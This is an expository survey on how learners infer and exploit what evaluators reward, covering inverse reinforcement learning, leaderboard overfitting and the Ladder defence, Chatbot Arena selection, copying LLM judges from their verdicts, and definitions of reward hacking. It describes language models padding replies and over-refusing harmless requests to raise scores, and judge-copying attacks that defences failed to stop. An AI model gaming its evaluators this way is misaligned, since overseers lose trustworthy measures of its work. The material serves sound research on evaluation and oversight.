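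Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. The margin alone cannot distinguish the actual reward from the shaped one, because the margin for checking first is 0.8 under both.

This ambiguity matters when conditions change, but is harmless if the learner only has to copy the agent under the same conditions. Suppose the learner weights the future more heavily, with γ = 0.95. Under the actual reward, checking first is still better, by 1.9 to 1. Under the shaped reward, checking first returns 18 − 0.95 × 18 = 0.9, so the learner would close the case at once and the customer would get no refund.

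A change in the environment can have the same effect. If half of customers reply "thanks" to a follow-up message, a reward of 2 for each reply averages 1 per message, the same as a reward of 1 for sending the message whether or not the customer replies. The agent's behaviour cannot show which reward is right. If 90% of customers start replying, the first reward rises to an average of 1.8 per message and the second stays at 1. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that however slightly the discount factor or the environment changes, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well will be as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

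### Learning from imperfect behaviour

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a method that assumes perfect behaviour can find no sensible reward for someone who checks the order on most days but not all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem with data on how people drive. Their solution makes better-rewarded behaviour exponentially more likely, but not certain:

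P(path) = e^(return of path) / (sum of e^(return) over all possible paths).

Each extra point of return multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. With only two paths, this is the sigmoid formula that reward models use for comparisons. In the refund example, the agent would check first 69% of the time and close at once 31% of the time. The method is named after entropy, a measure of randomness, because it keeps its predictions as random as possible while matching the rewards that the demonstrator earned.

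An observer can learn more from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If an agent always checks first, the observer learns that checking is better but not by how much. If the agent checks first 69% of the time, the observer can calculate a lead of 0.8 points and rule out the zero reward, under which the agent would check first half the time. Skalse and Abate proved this more generally. If the agent really does choose in this noisy way, enough data will let the observer rank every possible policy correctly in the environment where it collected the data, while data from a perfect agent usually identifies only the best policies. The observer cannot detect shaping in either case.

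All of this depends on the demonstrator's mistakes being random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later version of the method, which models the demonstrator as maximising the return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Neither version fits someone who makes the same mistake every day, and the learner will treat that mistake as a preference.

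### Preferences or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, p(R). The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. The following four pairs fit the agent who checks first and then pays the refund.

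| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Refunds are good | The agent wants to help customers and succeeds |
| Picks the worst option | Refunds are bad | The agent wants to avoid refunds and always fails |
| Ignores the reward | Zero | The agent follows a routine and wants nothing |
| Looks one step ahead | One point for each thing the agent does | The agent enjoys every step for its own sake |

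More data will not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the learner does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

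Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, although scientists routinely use simplicity to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and their argument has three steps.

First, any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last two pairs in the table come close to this minimum, because each is little more than the behaviour with a short instruction attached. Second, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few characters to the program. The agent who wants refunds and the agent who hates them are therefore about equally simple. Third, the explanation people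 would find reasonable is probably much more complicated than the behaviour, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would need thousands of such details.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any programming language that can express these simple operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, and someone might still find a compact theory of human error. Even without the third, the second is a serious problem, because a preference for short programs gives the learner no reason to serve a person's wishes rather than their exact opposite.

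People judge one another's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. These assumptions vary somewhat. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

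In practice, a weak assumption rules out the most absurd pairs. For example, a learner could assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the agent who always fails. This assumption doesn't resolve harder ambiguities. An agent who closes every case immediately may value speed, or may wrongly believe that refunds go out automatically. Both explanations are reasonable, but they call for opposite kinds of help.

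### Stronger assumptions and more evidence

One way to improve these inferences is to describe human error more accurately. Some researchers have built specific biases into the planner, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred the strength of the bias together with the person's preferences. This works only for biases the researchers have thought of. The description can never be perfect, so the quality of the results depends a good deal on how much inaccuracy the method can tolerate.

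Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong a learner's assumptions about a person's behaviour can be and still let it infer their preferences. A learner that assumes random mistakes can misjudge how frequent they are and still rank all policies correctly, but it cannot be wrong about anything else. If it needs only the best policy, it can be wrong about much more, provided the person's most common action in every state is the best one. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. For example, if agents close 60% of refund cases immediately because the "close" button is the first one on the screen, a learner that assumes random mistakes will conclude that they prefer closing. Habits and biases often make a bad action the most common one, and the method then fails.

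Observing the same person under varied conditions helps with a different part of the problem. With γ = 0.95, an agent would still check first under the actual reward but close at once under the shaped one, so one day's work would distinguish the two rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing demonstrators under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity when demonstrators choose noisily. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments. Their algorithm recovers the reward as fully as theory permits, and the number of experiments grows only logarithmically. Neither result resolves Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because an agent who deliberately fails at a goal in every environment behaves the same as one who succeeds at the opposite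 goal.

A learner can also combine observation with questions. If asked to compare a minute of checking an order with closing a case at once, an agent with the actual reward would choose closing, by 1 to 0, while one with the shaped reward would choose checking, by 18 to 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general account of how different sources of data remove different parts of the ambiguity. But answers are also behaviour, so the learner has to assume that people mostly choose what they prefer when asked. This is another normative assumption, but a weaker one than assuming that people act well over a long series of steps.

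### When the person helps the learner

So far the demonstrator has worked as if nobody were watching, but someone training a new colleague slows down, explains, and shows where the spare supplies are, even though this isn't the fastest way to do the job. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot gains by learning and the human by teaching. A robot that copied the human's reward would learn to want coffee for itself after watching the human drink it every morning, whereas the robot in this game learns to want the human to have coffee.

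In the paper's example, the players make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own production is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert working alone would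 do so only at 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a simulated robot that learned by watching someone steer it around a grid. An expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, which showed the robot little about the rest of the grid. A teacher also visited the second-best spot. Across 500 randomly generated reward functions, robots that watched the teacher did better on all three measures. A follow-up, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found the same pattern in cooking. Many ingredients suit several recipes, so a person who picks any suitable one leaves the robot unsure which recipe they want, while a cooperative person picks one that indicates the recipe.

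The demonstrators in the grid experiment were programs that knew how the robot would learn. The best joint strategy also assumes that both players have agreed on it beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. Without an agreement, a robot might mistake something the person did out of habit for a lesson. The game further assumes that the evaluator wants the learner to find the criteria, but an examiner worried about cheating would have reason to reveal as little as possible.

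### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model's behaviour to infer the criteria that its training rewarded. An outside auditor who cannot see a company's reward model could in principle reconstruct it from the text the trained model produces.

In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a known reward. They then fitted a new reward function that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the model before training. This function classified unseen sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training the smaller model afresh with the recovered reward reduced the probability of toxic output from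 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as the original reward did.

The recovered reward was not unique. Fitting it for 60 rounds produced 60 versions, and eight that performed about equally well gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what the training rewarded. The inference was also easier than it would be in an audit, because the researchers had already sorted the text by toxicity.

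Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, needed less sorting at this stage. Their method compares a trained model with its baseline, the same model before training on the reward. This matters because most of what a model does, such as writing grammatical sentences, was there before and reveals nothing about the reward. They assume that training made each response more or less likely according to its reward:

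P(response after training) ∝ P(response before training) × e^(reward).

If a padded reply became three times as likely and a short one half as likely, the padded reply's reward is higher by ln 3 − ln 0.5, or about 1.8 points. Calculating this directly for every possible response is impractical. Beigi and colleagues instead show a second network one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and train it to identify the trained model's response. The score the network learns to give each response is the recovered reward. A whole response counts as a single step, so the shaping problem reduces to an unknown constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers to that prompt.

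The next step was to split the score into parts. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one response. Each active feature adds to or subtracts from the score. GPT-4o labelled each feature by summarising what the passages that activated it most strongly had in common.

The last step looks for features behind reward hacking. It needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacked responses. It flags a feature if the feature raises the score on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For example, it would flag a feature that usually adds 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, if that feature added an average of 0.9 points on the hacked examples.

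To check the recovered rewards, Beigi and colleagues trained models on five public reward models, which they treated as the true rewards. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but the detailed results are a little lower, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between rankings and 0.86 to 0.91 between scores. New models trained on the recovered rewards were nearly as good as the originals. GPT-4 picked their answers over the originals' 46% to 49% of the time.

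The paper also claims a precision of more than 90% in detecting hacked responses, meaning that over nine in ten flagged responses were hacked, but its results do not include a precision figure. In those results, a hacked response got a higher hacking score than a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For padding, length alone achieved 79%, compared with 88% for the full method.

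All three kinds of hacking were known in advance: padding, refusing harmless requests, and exploiting the errors of a deliberately imperfect reward. The method traced padding to 22 features in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and long lists. Penalising the flagged features also cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90%. But the method needed examples of each hack first, so an auditor could not rely on it to find one that nobody had thought of.

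A more basic reason for needing those examples is that the "true reward" in these experiments is the scoring rule, including any flaws it has. A perfect reconstruction of a reward model that favours length would also favour length, and no one could tell from the model's behaviour alone that this is a mistake. The examples add a human judgement about what the reward should have been, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

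### Whether the model has the objective that fits

A recovered reward can fit a model's behaviour without being a goal that the model pursues. As Skalse and Abate point out, this difference does not matter if the reward is used only to imitate a demonstrator. But an auditor who wants to predict what a model will do in a new situation needs more than a reward that fits its observed behaviour.

A good fit is weak evidence on its own, because every behaviour fits some reward. The formula in *IR3* would produce a reward for any two models that can write the same responses. If a developer trained a model only to copy the style of an encyclopedia, with no reward, the method would still assign encyclopedic answers a high reward. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can explain the same model, and aim only for one that faithfully explains how training changed its behaviour.

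Inferred criteria are better supported if they predict new behaviour. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*) asked models to choose what a speaker would say in situations such as judging a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. The options ranged from blunt to kind. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and appearing to be a certain sort of speaker. These weights predicted held-back choices with about half the error of randomly chosen weights. But they also changed when the prompt told a model to be informative or kind, and changed more than people's did. The weights therefore describe how a model behaves under a particular instruction and may not reflect any lasting objective.

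The best evidence comes from situations in which the possible explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose training rewarded long answers, and the model now pads everything it writes. Padding may have become a habit, or the model may have learned that length raises its score and be padding for that reason. Both explanations fit every answer from training. An experimenter could tell the model that the marker now prefers short answers. A model that pads out of habit would continue, while one that pads to score well would stop. A model that does what people ask might stop too, so the experimenter would also need to test a case in which the marker and the user want different things.

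## Learning what judges and leaderboards reward through repeated submissions

Unlike an auditor who reconstructs a reward from a model's behaviour, many learners can query their evaluator directly, at least in a limited way. They submit work, get a score, revise the work and resubmit it, and from each score they learn a little more about what the evaluator rewards. Machine learning competitions are the best-studied case because their evaluators are simple enough to analyse with exact mathematics.

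### How scores give away a hidden test

In a typical competition, the host publishes a set of test items, such as photographs to sort into good and bad, and keeps the correct labels secret. Entrants submit a label for every item, and a public leaderboard shows the share each entrant got right. The host wants a program that labels new photographs well, so the score matters only as an estimate of the program's accuracy on them.

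Each score also reveals something about the secret labels. Suppose the test has 4,000 items with two equally likely labels, and an entrant submits random guesses. The number of correct guesses will usually be within about 60 of 2,000, and learning the exact number provides about 7 bits of information on average. Knowing every label would take 4,000 bits, so one score is harmless, but several hundred may not be.

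How much harm they do depends on whether the entrant uses earlier scores to choose later submissions. An entrant might instead prepare k sets of guesses in advance, submit them all and report the best score. Every set has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will score higher. On a test with n items, the probability that any of the k scores misses the truth by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2nε²).

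This limit grows only linearly with the number of submissions, k, but shrinks exponentially as ε increases. The best score therefore overstates true performance by roughly √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how much faster the error grows when an entrant learns from the scores. Their entrant submits k sets of random guesses for n items, keeps the sets that scored above half, and labels each item by majority vote among them. Each kept set beats chance by about 0.4/√n per item. Adding up the votes of m such sets multiplies this advantage by m but the random noise by only √m, so the combined submission beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

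The table compares the two entrants on a test of 4,000 items. Both are guessing, so their true accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Submissions | Best score, all guesses fixed in advance | Score after combining the better guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% |
| 2,000 | 52.7% | 65.5% |

Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public score. The combined submission scored far above chance on those 4,000 but at chance on the other 8,000, so the entrant had recovered some of the public labels without learning anything about the photographs. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because the method works with any score accurate to about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded to five decimal places.

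### Publishing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. The host stores the entrant's best published score and a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the host works out its score privately.
3. If this beats the stored score by more than the margin, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, publishes it and stores it. Otherwise the host shows the old score again.

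An entrant whose current score is 80% still sees 80% after a new submission that scores 80.6% or 70%. If the new submission scores 81.3%, the entrant sees 81%.

The protection comes from how little information these replies can carry. With a margin of η, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most about 1/η times, so a margin of 0.01 allows about 100 improvements no matter how many submissions the entrant makes. A list of when the improvements came and how large they were contains all the feedback the entrant received. For k submissions, that list takes only about (1/η) × log(k/η) bits, which limits how closely later submissions can fit the hidden labels.

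The remaining error has two parts, the margin itself and a statistical error of about √(log(kn) / (ηn)). A smaller margin reduces one and increases the other. The best balance gives a total error of about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

With 4,000 items, going from 500 to 2,000 submissions raises this quantity from 0.154 to 0.158, while √(k/n) doubles from 0.35 to 0.71. Both expressions leave out constants, and the Ladder's guarantee covers the worst case, so actual errors can be much smaller. When Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder, the published score stayed within the range expected from chance alone. They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even when entrants ignore their scores.

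The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Keeping an accurate score for every submission is much harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can do this for more than about n² submissions that build on earlier replies.

This protection also deprives honest entrants of feedback on small improvements. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two differ on 5% of 4,000 items, the margin is about 0.35 percentage points. An entrant whose submission is really 0.2 points better then gets the same reply as one whose submission is worse. Several small gains can add up to one large enough to be published, but the entrant has to keep building on changes without knowing which of them helped.

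This drawback may be minor in practice. Blum and Hardt applied the self-adjusting version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and it produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own system. Within the top ten, two submissions swapped places in the final ranking and three changed places in the public one. However, there had been little overfitting in that competition, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it prevents overfitting.

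The guarantee also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if an entrant has ten accounts, the host needs ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, which removes the assumption.

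In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later found an attack that substantially biased the original mechanism. The paper's new version adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the published score. For n items, its error shrinks like n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. With 4,000 items, these rates give 0.036 and 0.063, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

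### Charging for overfitting

A leaderboard shows only how good the best submission is. Data analysts have many other questions, such as whether a pattern in their data is real, and they usually check their answers on data they have set aside, called a holdout set. Reusing a holdout set causes the same problem as reusing a leaderboard. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable version that gives analysts only indirect access to the holdout data.

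The analyst measures something on the training data, such as a program's accuracy. The algorithm, called Thresholdout, compares this figure with the same measurement on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The noise hides how much any single item contributed, a technique from differential privacy, which is a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members.

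Agreement doesn't use up the budget, so the budget limits how often an analyst can be wrong rather than how often they can ask. With n items in the holdout, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the label. Their analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. Its accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but its answers could be off by up to four points.

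The Ladder and the reusable holdout stop a learner from fitting the particular items in a test, but they don't change what the test rewards. If the people who labelled the photographs preferred bright ones whatever their quality, a program that learned to rate bright photographs highly would score well on the old test and on any new test labelled by the same people.

### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

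Luck and learning are harder to separate on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 11 points wins about 52% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 100 points wins about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only one. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.

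A company that publishes the best of many private scores gains partly from luck. To show this, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was noise, but a company free to choose could have published the higher score.

How much luck can add to a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It simulated identical entries instead and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback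 on Figure 7*, a technical note linked to the dispute, gives a formula for this gain that has the same √(log k / n) form as the one for submissions fixed in advance. The Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually correct a lucky score.

LMArena's figure is the better estimate of luck alone, but a company also selects for versions that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of this gap may be noise too, but new votes would confirm any part of it that reflects a real preference.

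LMArena sees this as the leaderboard working as intended. According to The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That defence is fair if the goal is to please voters. It is weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability, or if the model they can use differs from the one that was ranked. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

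Private tests also supply companies with data. The share of Arena prompts that Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one version on the Arena to 19.4% with three. To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn what this judge rewards on this kind of question, but not how much it would gain with human voters.

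### Copying an LLM judge

An LLM judge will score any text a learner sends, so its replies can reveal how it scores texts in general, while a competition's scores can reveal only the labels of one test. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported how well a learner can copy a judge from its verdicts alone. They targeted four LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and a dedicated reward model, UniRRM. Most of the copies were small models with one to two billion parameters.

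The LLM judges' verdicts were fairly consistent whether they scored answers from 1 to 10, compared them in pairs or ranked them. Comparisons and rankings derived from a judge's scores each matched the ones it gave directly 88.7% of the time. Its direct comparisons and direct rankings agreed 95.0% of the time. One set of scores can therefore be used to train a model that imitates the judge in all three formats. For example, if a judge gives three answers scores of 8, 6 and 5, those scores also provide three comparisons and a ranking without another query.

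The table shows how often a copy with 1.7 billion parameters matched each LLM judge on one of the two sets of questions.

| Judge | Same score | Within one point | Same comparison | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |

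The study's main accuracies of 73.3%, 87.0% and 71.6% all come from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 73.3% figure includes any score within one point as a match. Larger copies did better, and one with 32 billion parameters matched about 90% of GPT-5.4's comparisons on the other set of questions.

Sun and colleagues treat about 300 queries as a low budget and about 2,000 as a normal one. At the smallest budget they tested, the copy of GPT-5.4 matched more than 70% of comparisons and came within one point on about half the scores. Their method favoured questions that were varied, that the copy answered with low confidence, or that might expose its biases. Selecting questions this way helped only a little. With random questions, the copy's agreement with GPT-5.4's comparisons fell from 78.3% to 74.0% on one set and from 77.1% to 75.8% on the other.

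These figures probably overstate how much the copies learned about a particular judge, because competent judges often agree anyway. In Laskar and colleagues' customer-support study, for example, all five judges ranked the same model first. A stricter test would compare each copy with a similar model that had never seen the judge's verdicts. Sun and colleagues instead compare their copies with those made by other methods.

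None of the three defences they tried prevented copying:

- A detector looked for unusual patterns in the queries. It passed both sets of copying queries, though one only narrowly, with a score of 0.924 against a threshold of 0.922.
- A change to the judge that was meant to make its outputs harder to learn from reduced the copies' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points at most.
- A hidden statistical watermark was easy to detect in the judge's own text but left no detectable trace in the copies. A likely reason is that a copy learns mainly from scores, and a single number has little room for a watermark.

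### What carries over to other judges

A learner can also train directly on a judge's scores without building a copy of it. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write instructions for a second model, which was kept fixed and answered the user's question. A judge, Command R+, scored the answer from 1 to 10, and this score was the small model's reward.

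On a standard set of 160 questions, the average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 for the smallest answering model, from 7.83 to 8.18 for a larger one, and from 8.06 to 8.22 for the largest. Scores also rose with three judges not used in training. For the smallest answering model, the average rose from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. On a different benchmark scored out of 100, the gain was 3.5 points with the original judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

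Human experts, unlike the judges, scored the two sets of answers almost equally. Without knowing which answers came from the trained system, they gave those answers an average of 6.24 and ordinary answers 6.22. On mathematics and reasoning questions, where the judge's scores rose among the most, final answers were correct 44.2% of the time with the trained instructions and 45.9% without them. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judges were rewarding layout, because the new answers set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs with clear headings.

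Despite the paper's title, the system seems to have learned a preference that several AI judges share but people do not. This makes checking a high score with a second AI judge a weaker safeguard. The judges in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may be less influenced by layout, but judges with similar training could still share other biases. Human inspection would not have caught the problem either, since reviewers who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of the new answers as manipulated and 12% of the ordinary ones.

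### A judge's verdicts and its criteria

A learner can predict most of a judge's verdicts without understanding its criteria. Suppose thorough answers are usually long in the sample the learner sends to the judge. A copy of the judge that rewards length and one that rewards thoroughness will both match most of the verdicts, so an overall agreement of 87% cannot show which one the learner has built. The two copies disagree when a short, thorough answer competes with a long, empty one, and such pairs may be rare in the sample. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, but here the learner can send the judge the pairs that would resolve it.

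Alazraki and colleagues' system shows that a learner can raise a judge's scores without any usable account of the judge's criteria. Some of its instructions were readable plans for an answer. Others repeated the same phrases or, in one variant of the experiment, were strings of characters with no apparent meaning, yet they still raised the scores. Training produced instructions that worked with this judge, but people had to study the resulting answers to guess why.

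A judge model can also have information about which answer is better that its verdicts don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 openly available judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Simple classifiers, one trained on each judge's internal activity, agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. Some of that agreement came from surface features, since the shorter answer was usually right in this set. With the influence of length and eight other such features removed, agreement was still 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

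A copy trained on these judges' verdicts would learn their mistakes, and the verdicts would not reveal the better information inside the judges. But the result does not show that the judges hold the right criteria and ignore them. As Mukherjee and Sitaram stress, finding information in a model's activity does not prove that the model used it to reach its verdict. The advantage also disappeared on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

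A copy of the judge helps a learner get high scores mainly by allowing unlimited practice. After a few thousand queries to the original, the learner can test a million drafts on the copy, so a query limit protects a judge less than it seems to. The risk is that heavy optimisation will also find mistakes in the copy that the original may not share.

A copy can also help people who aren't trying to raise a score. A company that pays an outside supplier to grade its support conversations could send a copy thousands of pairs of replies that differ only in length, order or dialect, and look for bias without paying for each verdict. It could also study the copy's internal activity, which the supplier's service does not expose. In openly available judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found internal pathways that carry length and position bias and switched them off. But a small copy may not have the same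 biases as the original, so the company would still need to confirm its findings with a few queries to the real judge.

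## Serving the evaluator's purpose and gaming its score

A learner that has worked out what its evaluator rewards can use that knowledge to serve the evaluator's purpose, by achieving what the people behind the evaluation want, or to game the score, by raising it at the expense of what they want. Both often lead to the same work. A support agent who discovers that the evaluator checks accuracy will start double-checking refund dates, whether the aim is to help customers or to score well.

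### Where the score and the goal disagree

The two uses part only where the scoring rule and the intended goal rank two options in opposite orders. Let S(x) be the score that option x would receive and G(x) how well it achieves the goal. The rule and the goal disagree about x and y if

S(x) > S(y) and G(x) < G(y).

A learner serves the evaluator's purpose if it recognises the disagreement and chooses y, and games the score if it chooses x because of x's score. In the support company example, x is the long explanation of the refund policy and y is the one-line message confirming the refund.

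Whether a learner is gaming the score depends on its beliefs as well as its choice. A learner that writes long replies because it thinks customers want detail is trying to serve them and failing. It would write shorter replies if it learned that customers prefer them, while a learner that is gaming the score would do so only if the marker preferred them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies the same comparison to whole policies. In its example, a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result, even though the reward ignores the kitchen.

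Such harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a learner can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect scoring rule therefore leaves room for gaming, though the proof does not establish how often a learner would encounter such a disagreement or notice it.

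*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the score makes it worse at the true goal than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. A support model that pads its replies but solves more problems than its predecessor would not count as reward hacking, though it would still be gaming by the definition above if it padded them knowing that customers preferred short ones. The baseline test is useful to a company deciding whether to release the new model, but it does not show how the model uses what it knows.

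When the score and the goal agree, a model's behaviour does not reveal which one it is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore measures reward-seeking by changing what models believe.

### Short proofs, house style and flattery

Suppose a student learns that an examiner likes short proofs. A complete proof in six lines shows the same understanding as one in twelve, so shortening a proof gains marks without undermining the exam's purpose. If the examiner also tends to overlook missing steps, the student could leave out the one step they cannot prove. That would be gaming, because the exam exists to test whether the student can prove the result.

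A writer who adopts a magazine's house style, even while disliking it, serves the purpose of the evaluation, because the publisher wants a consistent magazine. But if the writer knows that the editor trusts articles with many quotations, and adds irrelevant ones to hide thin reporting, that is gaming. Adapting to an evaluator's taste is therefore gaming only if it deprives the people behind the evaluation of something they wanted.

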